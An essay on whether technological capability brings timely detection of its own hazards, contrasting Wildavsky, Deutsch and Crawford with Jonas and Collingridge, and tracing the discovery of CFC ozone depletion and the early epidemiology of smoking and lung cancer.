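# Does Powerful Technology Reveal Its Own Hazards?

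## The claim, its defenders and its critics

Technology often does harm that its makers did not foresee. Refrigerants thinned the ozone layer, tobacco caused lung cancer, lead in petrol and paint poisoned children, and coal and oil warmed the climate. Modern science revealed each of these harms, and some writers on technology generalise from that record. They hold that greater technical capability also brings better knowledge of its effects, so a more powerful civilisation is better able to see the dangers it creates. Their critics hold that the power to act grows faster than the ability to foresee the consequences. Philosophers, political scientists and lawyers have debated this since the 1970s, mostly over nuclear power, pollution and cars, and the question has come up again with AI. The debate bears on how much a society should insist on knowing about a new technology before adopting it.

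A hypothetical wood glue illustrates the terms used here. A firm starts selling the glue for kitchen chairs in 2000, and it turns brittle after eight years. The brittleness is a *hazard*, a property of a technology that can cause serious harm, whether or not anyone knows of it. The hazard exists from the first sale. Chairs start to collapse in 2008, but their owners blame the carpenter until 2011, when a testing laboratory publishes measurements that tie the collapses to the glue. This is *detection*, the point at which published evidence makes a hazard credible to specialists. The *detection lag*, the time from first wide use to detection, is eleven years. Eight of those years are *latency*, the part of the lag set by how long the harm takes to appear. Shops keep selling the glue until a recall in 2015, so the *action lag*, the time from detection to measures that substantially cut exposure,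 is four years.

Better record-keeping could have saved most of the three years during which people blamed the carpenter, but none of the other eight. To avoid those eight years, someone would have had to age the glue artificially by baking it in an oven, or know enough chemistry to predict what it would do.

### The argument and its three strengths

Written out in steps, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

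1. A civilisation that gains technical capability also gains better instruments and better theories.
2. With better instruments and theories, it learns what its technologies do to people and their surroundings.
3. Once people know of a harm, they prevent it or cut it down.
4. Therefore a civilisation that gains technical capability becomes better protected against its own technology.

The first premise is the most plausible, since the chemistry that lets a firm make a new compound also helps a laboratory measure it. But it can fail, because people build the instruments that somebody will pay for, and a firm can know how to make a compound by the tonne while nobody knows how to detect traces of it in a child's blood. The second premise depends on somebody measuring in the right place, after the harm has had time to appear. The third depends on politics and money as much as on science. A reader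 who accepts the first two premises but rejects the third would conclude that technology reveals its hazards but that this does little good.

How much the argument promises also depends on how strongly one reads it. The philosopher John Danaher, in *Techno-Optimism*, examined the broader belief that technology plays a key role in making good prevail over bad. He found a cluster of views there, some weak and some strong, and concluded that the strong ones are indefensible while a modest one may survive. The narrower belief about hazards comes apart in a similar way, into three versions:

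- **Eventual detection:** people find the hazards of a technology sooner or later.
- **Timely detection:** people find them early enough to prevent most of the harm.
- **Keeping pace:** when capability grows, the finding of hazards speeds up at least as fast as the creation of them.

It is easy to believe that a powerful technology's hazards will eventually be detected. The belief is compatible with any number of deaths before the discovery, and it is nearly impossible to refute because nobody can cite an undiscovered hazard as a counterexample.

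Timely detection requires much more. Whether a lag is short enough depends on how fast the product spreads and how bad the harm is. Ten years of ignorance about a glue in a few hundred kitchens means some bruises, but the same delay can be disastrous for something in every kitchen or in the air. The action lag matters too, since people keep getting hurt until somebody changes something.

The claim that detection keeps pace with the creation of hazards is about rates, and it is easy to state too loosely. Suppose ten new hazards come into use each year and people detect eight, so the backlog grows by two a year. If capability doubles and both numbers double with it, detection speeds up in proportion to creation, but the backlog now grows by four a year. "At least as fast" therefore has to mean that the additional hazards found each year match the additional hazards created, and even then the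 backlog keeps growing by two a year. This version of the claim also doesn't guarantee timely detection, because counting treats all hazards as equal and a society could keep pace on the count while missing the most important one.

### The defenders

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the argument its best-known form. His letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error*, is dated 1 April 1979, a few days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Critics of nuclear power took the accident as proof that engineers had not done enough to remove risk beforehand. Wildavsky replied that their demand, that nobody should try anything without a guarantee against error, would also have stopped the steam engine. He argued that people make technology safer over time by using it, because first models are rarely reliable and engineers fix their faults as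 they gain experience. In his view, a society that permits fewer trials makes fewer mistakes to learn from, so more of the error already built into its technology stays uncorrected.

He turned this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which contrasts two strategies. Anticipation means predicting a harm and preventing it. Resilience means learning from harm after it occurs and recovering in better shape. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, writing for Econlib, explain that anticipation often fails because a regulator must know what will happen, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making something else worse. Resilience requires less foresight, but it depends on resources that are useful against almost any harm, such as wealth, knowledge, energy and competent organisations. Societies build these up through decentralised trial and error. In *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*,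 his review of the book for Reason, Walter Olson describes this process as many people making small forays into the unknown, in which some are harmed and the rest learn where the danger lies before they commit themselves.

Wildavsky's main evidence is that richer societies live longer and suffer fewer injuries at work. Martin Katzman (1988), in the *Cato Journal*'s *Book Reviews*, thought this was undoubtedly right on average but doubtful at the margin, since relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada. The figures are also hard to use in support of premise two, because Katzman attributes more of the fall in mortality to better nutrition, shelter and sanitation than to medical technology. Those improvements would lengthen lives whether or not people were any good at finding new hazards, and life expectancy could keep rising even if a slow poison offset part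 of the gain.

Wildavsky's argument depends on timely detection, at least for ordinary hazards. Small trials limit the harm of learning only if problems appear while the trials are still small. He recognized this limit in the 1979 letter, writing that anticipating risk depends on experience or theory, and "[i]f experience is unsafe, only theory is left." He wanted planners to guard in advance against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if there had been any prospect of its dominating the energy industry. The book also grants that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. His theory therefore requires that no single technology become so common that a hidden fault in it would affect everyone at once. Leaded petrol and chlorofluorocarbons, the ozone-destroying refrigerants, both violated that condition. Katzman noted that a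 pessimist could still say it was too early to judge nuclear weapons, engineered microorganisms and chlorofluorocarbons. He answered by pointing to the abolition of plague and famine in advanced societies, which is a strong point about the benefits of risk-taking but does not address the pessimist's worry.

The physicist David Deutsch arrives at a similar policy from a theory of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. Nobody can predict knowledge that has yet to be created, so nobody can predict all the problems it will cause or their remedies. Precautions against foreseeable dangers do not protect against unforeseeable ones. In his view, the defence against those is a large stock of knowledge and wealth, and the ability to make more of both quickly.

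This needs the third version, keeping pace. If unforeseen problems will always arrive, a civilisation survives by solving them faster than they can ruin it. Deutsch claims only that the laws of nature do not forbid this, not that it will happen. Danaher distinguishes between believing that a good future is certain, probable or merely possible, and the word "soluble" puts Deutsch in the last group. His advice to hurry is supposed to close the gap between problems that people can solve and problems that they do solve in time. But hurrying also speeds up the laboratories that produce new hazards. The advice is good only if faster growth helps the finders more than it adds to their work, a factual question that a theory of knowledge cannot settle alone.

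Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, makes the most practical case of the three. In *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, he recommends an attitude he calls "solutionism". A solutionist accepts that progress brings pollution, accidents and carcinogens. He or she investigates at the first hint of trouble, then measures, diagnoses and monitors the problem until someone can prevent or cure the harm. Crawford counts this work as part of progress, and denies that a society has to trade progress against safety. He also argues that not every remedy is a device, since driving licences and campaigns against drunk driving made roads safer, along with seat belts.

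His leading example is Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation sponsored by fire insurers. People welcomed electric light as a safer replacement for open flames, but electricity at first made fires more frequent. Insurers noticed heavy losses in buildings they had thought safe, and some suspected a wave of arson. By the early 1890s investigators had traced the fires to faulty products and installations, such as exposed wiring and unsafe heating elements. One insurance executive recalled that petroleum had caused great fires in the 1850s until people learned its properties and wrote rules for its use. He proposed doing the same for electricity.

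Engineers at the laboratories tested wire by bending and stretching it, measuring the thickness of its copper and rubber, and soaking it in water to see whether current leaked. The laboratories bought goods on the open market so that manufacturers could not send in unusually good samples, and they inspected hundreds of factories. One toaster, meant to sell for ten cents, burst into flames after six minutes on a pine board. By 1923 the organisation had tested more than 35,000 types of electrical appliance and was labelling over half a billion items a year.

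All three premises hold in this story because a fire is obvious and follows the fault quickly, and because the insurers paid for the losses, kept records of them building by building, and could afford an investigation. Even so, they saw the losses before they understood the cause, and their first guess was wrong. Without that speed and the insurers' records, the outcome would have been far less certain. The laboratory was excellent at finding hazards that appeared within six minutes, but its toaster test used a square of sheet asbestos in place of bread, and asbestos fibres can cause cancer decades after people breathe them in.

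Crawford's other histories show how much work it takes to get from having science to having the right knowledge. An American law of 1938 required drug companies to test their products for safety before sale, but it did not specify which species to use, how many animals, or for how long. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration worked on these questions for about two decades. Their 1959 guidelines called for at least six dogs per dosage group and at least two weeks of observation, or four where symptoms took several days to appear.

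Read as history, Crawford's account supports eventual detection. He treats timely detection as a duty that people can meet if they investigate early and fund the work. He does not say that it happens unaided, and his complaint that the toxicologists got so little credit suggests that it does not. His denial of any trade-off with safety is a bolder claim. It requires detection to come close to keeping pace with new hazards, because if hazards appeared faster than investigators could find them, slowing down would improve safety.

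### The critics

Seven years before Wildavsky's letter, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *Technology and Responsibility* (1972) that predictive knowledge "falls behind the technical knowledge which nourishes our power to act". Earlier ethics, he writes, assumed that the effects of an act lay close to it in time and place, so a decent person with ordinary experience could know enough to act well. He argues that the effects of modern technology spread over the planet, last for generations and may be irreversible. The further the effects of people's actions reach, the greater their duty to know what they are doing, but Jonas thinks they cannot fully meet that duty because they cannot predict enough of those effects.

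Jonas gives two reasons for this. The first is that nobody suspected how vulnerable nature was until the damage had begun to show. The second is that technological effects accumulate, so each generation acts in a world the previous one has altered and faces new situations "for which the lessons of experience are powerless". This challenges the central assumption of Wildavsky's trial and error, that the next trial will resemble the last closely enough for its lesson to carry over. A second toaster does resemble the first, but doubling a planet's industry may change how the planet behaves rather than just enlarge the earlier effects.

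Jonas argues from "the excess of our power to act over our power to foresee" that ignorance of the ultimate effects is itself a reason for restraint. His conclusion holds only if timely detection fails for the largest harms, and his claim that prediction lags behind power also challenges the idea that foresight keeps pace with power. He measures neither lag, though, and his historical example supports both sides. He says the discovery that people were damaging nature gave rise to the science of ecology. That discovery came late, which counts against timely detection but not against eventual detection.

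Jonas and Wildavsky both think people are bad at prediction, but they disagree about what the first mistake would do. Wildavsky has in mind a faulty early model that hurts a few people and teaches everyone else, so he wants more trials. Jonas is thinking of a change to the whole biosphere, which would leave nobody outside the experiment to learn from the mistake. Each is probably right about his own kind of case. Most of the dispute is about which kind a given technology belongs to, and it would help to know that before the trial begins.

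David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, shifted attention from knowing about hazards to acting on them. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) sets out the argument of his books of 1980 and 1982. People can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if two conditions hold: they know about the effects, present or future, and they are able to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold together, which Collingridge calls the dilemma of control. Early on, a technology is easy to change but its harmful consequences are unknown, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow." His example is the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead. Seventy years later everyone could see them, but other technologies had grown up around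 the car, and altering it meant altering many of those as well.

Collingridge accepts that hazards are eventually detected, but denies that they are detected in time. His word "apparent" concedes eventual detection, and the second half of his dilemma depends on it. His reasoning also shows that the two lags are connected, which the four-step argument obscures. The longer a hazard goes undetected, the further the technology spreads and the slower and more expensive the repair becomes, so a long detection lag tends to lead to a long action lag. Collingridge does not discuss whether detection keeps pace with technology, but his dilemma implies that faster detection would help only if it outpaced people's growing dependence on the technology.

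Smog, another of Crawford's cases, fits this well. An article in an American medical journal warned of the dangers of car exhaust in 1923, but catalytic converters, which break down pollutants in the exhaust pipe, didn't become standard on new American cars until 1975. A version that also removes nitrogen oxides followed in 1981. The rare metals for each car required mining about a ton of rock. Control was expensive and slow, as Collingridge would have predicted, and it did nothing for people who breathed the polluted air in the meantime. But it was still much better than no control. By the early 1980s, emissions of nitrogen oxides were 76 per cent below 1960s levels, and emissions of carbon monoxide and unburned fuel were down 96 per cent.

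Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake comes to light quickly and costs little to undo. In practice this is close to Wildavsky's small trials. Croy objects that the advice requires foresight that Collingridge says nobody has. Making a decision easy to correct costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy answers that knowledge comes in degrees. The electric car was new in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908.

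*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, makes a similar point based on forty years of regulation. A new technology can cause harm in a familiar way. A novel factory, for example, still burns fuel and discharges substances whose behaviour chemists understand, so regulators can know what to look for before it opens. Most of the major successes in controlling environmental and safety risks over those decades involved familiar harms like these. Even then, pollution had usually spread before controls caught up, and the article counts this as success only where the environment can withstand the delay without suddenly collapsing. Risks that work through a newly identified mechanism have been much harder to manage.

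Timely detection of a harm therefore depends more on whether specialists understand its mechanism than on whether they know the product. Collingridge was too pessimistic about cases where they already understand the mechanism. His dilemma is strongest when the mechanism is still unknown as the technology spreads, as it was with the refrigerants that thinned the ozone layer.

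## Ozone: how instruments and chemistry exposed an unseen hazard

Early refrigerators pumped ammonia, sulphur dioxide, methyl chloride or dimethyl ether around a closed loop. When the loop corroded or cracked, the gas escaped into the room, where it could poison people, catch fire or explode. In the 1930s, chemists at General Motors led by Thomas Midgley replaced these gases with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), simple compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs do not burn, are not poisonous in ordinary use, and react with almost nothing. The philosopher of chemistry Joachim Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, traces them to the Belgian chemist Frederic Swarts, who made the first one in 1891 and saw no commercial use for such an inert substance.

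People notice an ammonia leak within seconds, so everyone in the trade knew the hazard a better refrigerant had to avoid, and Midgley's team avoided it with CFCs. But the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them survive in the open air for decades, long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Ozone in this layer, roughly 15 to 50 kilometres up, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Stricter safety tests in 1935 would not have revealed the danger to ozone because, as Schummer remarks, no chemist of the time imagined ozone depletion as a property a compound could have. Schummer adds that such simple, well-known molecules created an "illusion of perfect knowledge and safety".

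Manufacturers went on to put CFCs into air conditioners, spray cans, foams, solvents and fire extinguishers. Production of the two main ones rose from about 20,000 tonnes in 1945 to more than 800,000 in 1974. It grew by an average of over 13 per cent a year, doubling about every five and a half years. At that rate, annual production would have grown to about three and a half times its 1974 level if the hazard had stayed unknown for another ten years.

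### Measuring a gas that nobody feared

To find CFCs in ordinary air, chemists needed to measure extremely small amounts. Since the 1940s they had used gas chromatography to separate mixtures. A stream of nitrogen or helium pushes the sample through a packed tube. Each compound clings to the packing to a different degree, so each leaves the tube at a different time. But a tiny quantity was hard to detect as it came out.

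James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, solved this with the electron capture detector. A little radioactive metal inside it, such as nickel-63, gives off electrons, which flow to a positively charged terminal in a steady current. CFC molecules readily capture electrons, so the current dips when they pass through, and the size of the dip shows how much gas is present. The detector could register one part per trillion, roughly a drop of ink in twenty Olympic swimming pools.

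In 1971 Lovelock took an instrument for measuring CFCs on a ship bound for Antarctica. He had already found CFCs in the air over Ireland. Factories had made and sold them almost entirely in the northern hemisphere, so the amount in southern air would show how quickly the two hemispheres exchange air. A British funding agency had turned him down because its experts thought nobody could measure anything at parts per trillion, least of all with a home-made instrument. He built it anyway, and later recalled that it cost a few hundred pounds.

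Lovelock found CFCs all the way south across the Atlantic, and he and two colleagues reported this in *Nature* in 1973. He concluded that CFCs were accumulating because nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them. He and his colleagues also wrote that the gases posed no conceivable hazard, which was correct about poisoning, since the concentrations were minute. Although Lovelock had measured the right substance in the right place with the best instrument in the world, he did not detect the hazard because he had no reason to connect an inert gas with ozone.

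Lovelock's voyage only partly supports the optimists' premise that technical capability brings better instruments. The companies that made CFCs by the hundred thousand tonnes did not produce the detector, and a panel of experts tried to keep it off the voyage. CFCs were also much easier to track than a pollutant that occurs in nature. Because they came from factories, Lovelock could assume that any trace of them in southern air had travelled there.

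### From aircraft exhaust to spray cans

Meanwhile, chemists were learning about the stratosphere for other reasons. Ultraviolet light there splits ordinary oxygen molecules (O2) into single atoms, and each atom joins another O2 molecule to make ozone (O3). Ozone also absorbs ultraviolet light and breaks up, and the freed atom usually makes ozone again. Scientists had understood this cycle since 1930. But when they measured the reaction speeds in the laboratory, they calculated that the atmosphere should hold more ozone than it did, so something else had to be destroying it. They suspected catalysts, substances that speed up a reaction without being used up, so a small quantity can destroy a lot of ozone.

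Plans for supersonic airliners made this question urgent, because the aircraft would fly in the stratosphere and release exhaust there. Chemists first examined the water vapour in the exhaust and found that it mattered little. In 1970 the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that nitric oxide destroys ozone, and a year later Harold Johnston pointed out that the aircraft would emit it directly. Newspapers followed the dispute closely, especially after physiologists warned of skin cancer. Other researchers worried about chlorine from the exhaust of the planned Space Shuttle. By 1973 chemists therefore understood fairly well how chlorine would affect ozone, but they knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere.

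F. Sherwood Rowland, a physical chemist at the University of California, Irvine, had read Lovelock's paper and saw a possible source. In the autumn of 1973 he suggested to Mario Molina, who had just joined his group, that they work out what finally becomes of CFCs. Their answer had four steps. CFCs accumulate in the lower atmosphere, where they last between 40 and 150 years. The only important way out is a slow drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light of a kind that never reaches the ground breaks off a chlorine atom. The chlorine atom then takes an oxygen atom from ozone:

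Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

The product, chlorine monoxide (ClO), meets one of the loose oxygen atoms and releases the chlorine again:

ClO + O → Cl + O2

Together the two reactions turn one ozone molecule and one oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine is then free to react again, and Molina and Rowland concluded that it would keep doing so for years, at about five times the rate of nitric oxide. They also saw that the damage would continue for some time after production stopped, because the CFCs already in the lower atmosphere would keep drifting upwards.

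Molina and Rowland did the work in the library in four months, relying entirely on measurements that other people had already published. They sent the paper to *Nature* in January 1974, which published it that year. The core of their model was right, but they had left out an important reaction that removes reactive chlorine, and some of the published reaction rates they used were inaccurate. As a result, they predicted a faster and longer-lasting ozone loss than anyone later measured.

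Counting from the mid-1940s, the detection lag for CFCs was about thirty years. Hardly any of it was latency, because Molina and Rowland calculated the hazard in advance, without waiting for illness or even a measurable loss of ozone. Researchers did not confirm a global decline in ozone until 1988. It took thirty years for a detector, a set of laboratory measurements and a public quarrel about aircraft to arrive, and nobody had funded any of these to find out whether refrigerants were harmful. Since the measurements were already in print by 1973, someone could perhaps have done the same calculation a few years earlier if they had thought of it.

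### Acting on a prediction

Rowland gave a press conference in September 1974, and Congress held hearings before the end of the year. A federal task force and two committees of the National Academy of Sciences largely supported the model. The industry set up its own committee, which disputed all four steps and pointed to volcanoes as a natural source of ozone depletion. In December 1978 the United States banned CFCs in "nonessential" spray cans. Canada, Sweden, Denmark and Norway soon followed. The action lag for American spray cans was a little over four years, and governments acted before anyone had observed the harm.

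In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, the political scientist Roger Pielke concludes that scientific uncertainty need not prevent action. Congress began with the uses that already had substitutes, where a ban would cost almost nothing even if the chemists were wrong. The science became less certain over the next few years. In 1982 the National Academy reported that the threat might be smaller than it had seemed, and opponents of regulation in Congress seized on this. Pielke also points out that DuPont, the largest producer, identified a replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980.

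His lesson holds better for hairspray than for refrigerators. Production of CFCs was still growing outside the United States in the early 1980s, and Japan and several West European countries, which had recently built plants to make them, resisted strict controls. The United Nations Environment Programme called for an international convention in 1981. Governments signed one in Vienna on 22 March 1985, but it provided only for research and future agreements, not cuts in production. The prediction had been enough in a handful of countries to end the uses that were cheapest to replace, but it is hard to say how much more it would have achieved elsewhere by itself.

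### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a loss of ozone over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. Scientists at the survey's Halley Bay station had measured ozone since the 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument designed in the 1920s. It compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly than the other, and so gives the total amount of ozone overhead. Scientists state this total in Dobson units, and 100 units is enough ozone to form a layer one millimetre thick if it were all at ground level. October averages at Halley Bay fell from around 300 units in the early years of the record to about 200 by 1984.

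NASA had been mapping ozone from a satellite since 1978, and according to a popular story, its computers threw the low readings away as errors. In Schummer's milder version, the NASA team seems to have spent several years mistaking the readings for measurement errors because it had no routine for finding patterns in so much data.

Scientists on the NASA team have given a different account, in which the software flagged every reading below 180 units as suspect, because nobody had seen values so low, but kept the readings. In 1984 they noticed a cluster of flags over Antarctica in the data for October 1983. They compared the flagged values with readings from a ground instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units and later turned out to be wrong. By then they had begun to trust the satellite data and had submitted a paper on the low values to a conference scheduled for August 1985,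 but the British team published first.

The surviving numbers fit this account better than the popular one. dpa-AFX's *2026 Ozone Hole Seventh Largest By Area* (2026) gives 194 units as the lowest value in the satellite record for 1979. That is above the threshold, so the software would have had nothing to flag that year. And because NASA had kept the data, its scientists could go back and show that the thinning covered an area the size of a continent, which no single station could have done. Still, the flag delayed them, because they had set it according to what they expected and the hazard was worse. A small group studying one long record from an old instrument found the thinning before the NASA team, which had far more data than it could examine.

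Modellers had missed the hole because they had calculated only reactions between gases. Molina and Rowland had said in 1974 that they were leaving out reactions on the surfaces of particles because too little was known about them. Those reactions turned out to be decisive over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, cuts off the polar air, which becomes cold enough for thin clouds of ice and nitric acid to form in the stratosphere. Most of the chlorine there is normally held in two fairly harmless compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. On the surface of the cloud particles, these react with each other and release chlorine in forms that even weak sunlight can break apart.

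The sun returns in spring, low on the horizon. Its visible light gets through and frees the chlorine, but the long slanting path through the atmosphere filters out the ultraviolet that would make new ozone. The second reaction in Molina and Rowland's cycle needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce under these conditions. Chlorine has another way round. Two molecules of chlorine monoxide join together, sunlight splits the pair, and both chlorine atoms go free:

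2 ClO → ClOOCl → 2 Cl + O2

With destruction running at full speed and production almost stopped, up to half the ozone can disappear within weeks.

In 1985 this was only one of several explanations. Some scientists thought that a peak in solar activity had produced extra nitrogen oxides, which then destroyed the ozone. Others thought that ozone-poor air was welling up from below, which would explain the loss without any chemistry. In August and September 1987 an American-led team flew research aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile into the vortex. They found too little nitrogen oxide for the solar theory, and trace gas measurements ruled out upwelling by showing that the air had been sinking. Chlorine monoxide rose to many times its normal level as the aircraft crossed into the vortex, and by mid-September ozone fell just where chlorine monoxide rose. These results convinced most specialists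 that chlorine was the cause.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying. The treaty set binding limits on CFCs, and later amendments turned these into a complete phase-out. The delegates had the British measurements but not yet proof of what caused the hole. Calculations had warned that CFCs could destroy ozone, but the measurements showed that the danger was much greater than calculated, and they probably made the treaty possible.

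### How much of this was luck

Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued in his Nobel lecture that humanity had been extremely lucky that industry built its refrigerants and propellants around chlorine rather than bromine. Bromine destroys ozone in much the same way, but by his estimate it is nearly a hundred times as dangerous atom for atom, because its compounds hold it less securely. If industry had used bromine instead, he argued, the world would have faced an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause.

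Industry might not have adopted bromine easily, since it costs more than chlorine and manufacturers used brominated compounds mainly in fire extinguishers. But Midgley's team chose chlorine because they wanted a gas that boiled at the right temperature and didn't poison people, not to protect the ozone layer. Their choice happened to leave several decades in which to learn of the hazard, and nothing in the optimistic argument guarantees that much time.

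Molina and Rowland's discovery looks less like a stroke of luck. Other chemists were already studying chlorine in the stratosphere because of the Shuttle. Even if Rowland had never read Lovelock's paper, anyone looking for a source of chlorine would probably have come across its published figures within a few years. If everyone had missed the link between CFCs and ozone loss, Farman's team would still have found the hole, but with no theory ready to explain it. In the meantime, CFC production would have grown without even the restrictions on spray cans.

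In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world in which production of ozone-depleting substances kept growing by 3 per cent a year, far more slowly than CFC production had grown before 1974. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. The severe losses at the poles lasted all year. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled during summer in the northern mid-latitudes.

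Early detection accounts for only part of this difference, because the simulation assumes that people never reacted, and they surely would have at some point before 2065. The simulation is more informative about warning signs. In it, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics stayed almost constant until about 2053, then fell to nearly zero in five years, once the air there had become cold enough for reactions like those over Antarctica. Anyone relying on tropical measurements would have been reassured for seventy years and then had almost no time to respond. People following Wildavsky's advice would have had hardly any early errors to learn from in this part of the atmosphere. There was an early sign at the poles, and luckily a few people were living there with an instrument that could detect it.

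### New gases and a slow recovery

The treaty worked partly because the industry had substitutes to sell. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), such as DuPont's HFC-134a, contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, some of them thousands of times as strong as carbon dioxide by weight. *Climate Change and the Complexity of Science*, an opinion article in State of the Planet, argues that even careful testing cannot catch every side effect. It cites HFCs as an example, saying that people did not know about the warming when they adopted them.

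Scientists recognized the climate hazard of HFCs with almost no delay. The atmospheric scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan had calculated in 1975 that CFCs trap heat, which gave chemists good reason to check closely related gases. In 1990 the first report of the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change included an estimate of the warming effect of HFC-134a, before the gas was in wide use. Yet governments did not agree to cut HFCs until the Kigali Amendment of 2016. They might still have accepted HFCs if they had fully considered the climate, since the ozone layer was the more urgent problem. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) reports that the 2022 scientific assessment estimated the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

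The ozone layer is recovering slowly. Levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole appeared. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment's projection that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The Antarctic date is ninety-two years after Molina and Rowland's paper. An executive summary of the next assessment came out in 2026, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

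The ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since the early 1990s. Its ozone shortfall peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes its size mainly to an unusually strong and persistent polar vortex, and notes that ozone inside the hole did not fall as low as in the worst years. The hole reached 10.5 million square miles at its largest. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports Newman's estimate that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Without long records and a model of the chemistry, someone comparing these two years could easily conclude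 that the treaty had failed.

Instruments also reveal cheating and inaccurate reporting. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported new emissions of a banned CFC, which they traced to eastern Asia. More recently, researchers have found a gap between the amount of HFC-23, an especially potent greenhouse gas, that countries report emitting and the amount measured in the air. The treaty's members discussed that gap at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026 and asked for more analysis. They also considered new monitoring stations for the regions with the poorest coverage, mostly in the Global South, but according to the Ozone Secretariat they could not agree on the arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision.

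## Tobacco and lead: how population studies exposed slow poisons

The scientists who flew into the polar vortex could see ozone fall where chlorine monoxide rose, but a doctor treating a man for lung cancer in 1945 had no comparable evidence of its cause. The disease appears decades after the first cigarette, some smokers never get it, and some non-smokers do. Asking about the patient's habits didn't help much either. Kinlen (2005), in *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*, recalls that 80 per cent of British men smoked in 1950, so most men with lung cancer, like most men with a broken leg, would have been smokers even if tobacco were harmless.

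Epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, avoids this problem by comparing groups. An epidemiologist asks whether smoking is more common among people with the disease than among similar people without it, or whether smokers get the disease more often than non-smokers. A difference too small to notice in one doctor's practice may be obvious among a thousand patients, although neither comparison can establish what made a particular patient ill.

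The first sign of trouble was a rise in annual lung cancer deaths in England and Wales, from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947, far faster than the population grew or aged. Some doctors attributed this to better diagnosis. The medical statistician Percy Stocks answered that recorded deaths from respiratory cancers had risen as quickly in country districts as in the cities with the best diagnostic facilities. The main suspected causes were cigarettes and polluted air, especially from cars and tarred roads. The pathologist Ernest Kennaway pointed to cigarettes, but as *Medicine and the Public* recounts, his statistical correlations had little influence because many people did not yet accept statistics as a legitimate kind of explanation.

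### The hospital interviews

Richard Doll, a physician, and Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician, took up the question for Britain's Medical Research Council. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) reported a case-control study, which compares the past of people who already have a disease (the cases) with that of people who do not (the controls). Between April 1948 and October 1949, twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel. Almoners, the hospital social workers of the time, interviewed these patients using a set questionnaire. For each lung cancer patient, an almoner also interviewed someone without cancer, of the same sex and five-year age group and usually in the same hospital. This gave 709 pairs, 649 of them men.

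Doll and Hill counted as a smoker anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for a year. That excluded the woman who had one cigarette a year after her Christmas dinner. Their figures for men were:

| | Non-smokers | Smokers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer patients | 2 | 647 | 649 |
| Control patients | 27 | 622 | 649 |

At first glance the two rows look alike, since 99.7 per cent of the cancer patients had smoked and so had 95.8 per cent of the controls. The contrast is in the small column of non-smokers. Among the cancer patients there were 647 smokers to 2 non-smokers, which is odds of about 324 to 1. Among the controls the odds were 622 to 27, or about 23 to 1. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

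(647 × 27) / (2 × 622) = 17,469 / 1,244 ≈ 14

Epidemiologists use this ratio because a case-control study cannot directly show how often smokers fall ill. Half of Doll and Hill's 1,298 men had lung cancer only because the investigators chose one control for each case. If they had interviewed twice as many controls with the same smoking habits, both numbers in the lower row would have doubled and the odds ratio would still have been 14. When a disease is rare, the odds ratio is also close to the relative risk, which is a smoker's chance of getting the disease divided by a non-smoker's.

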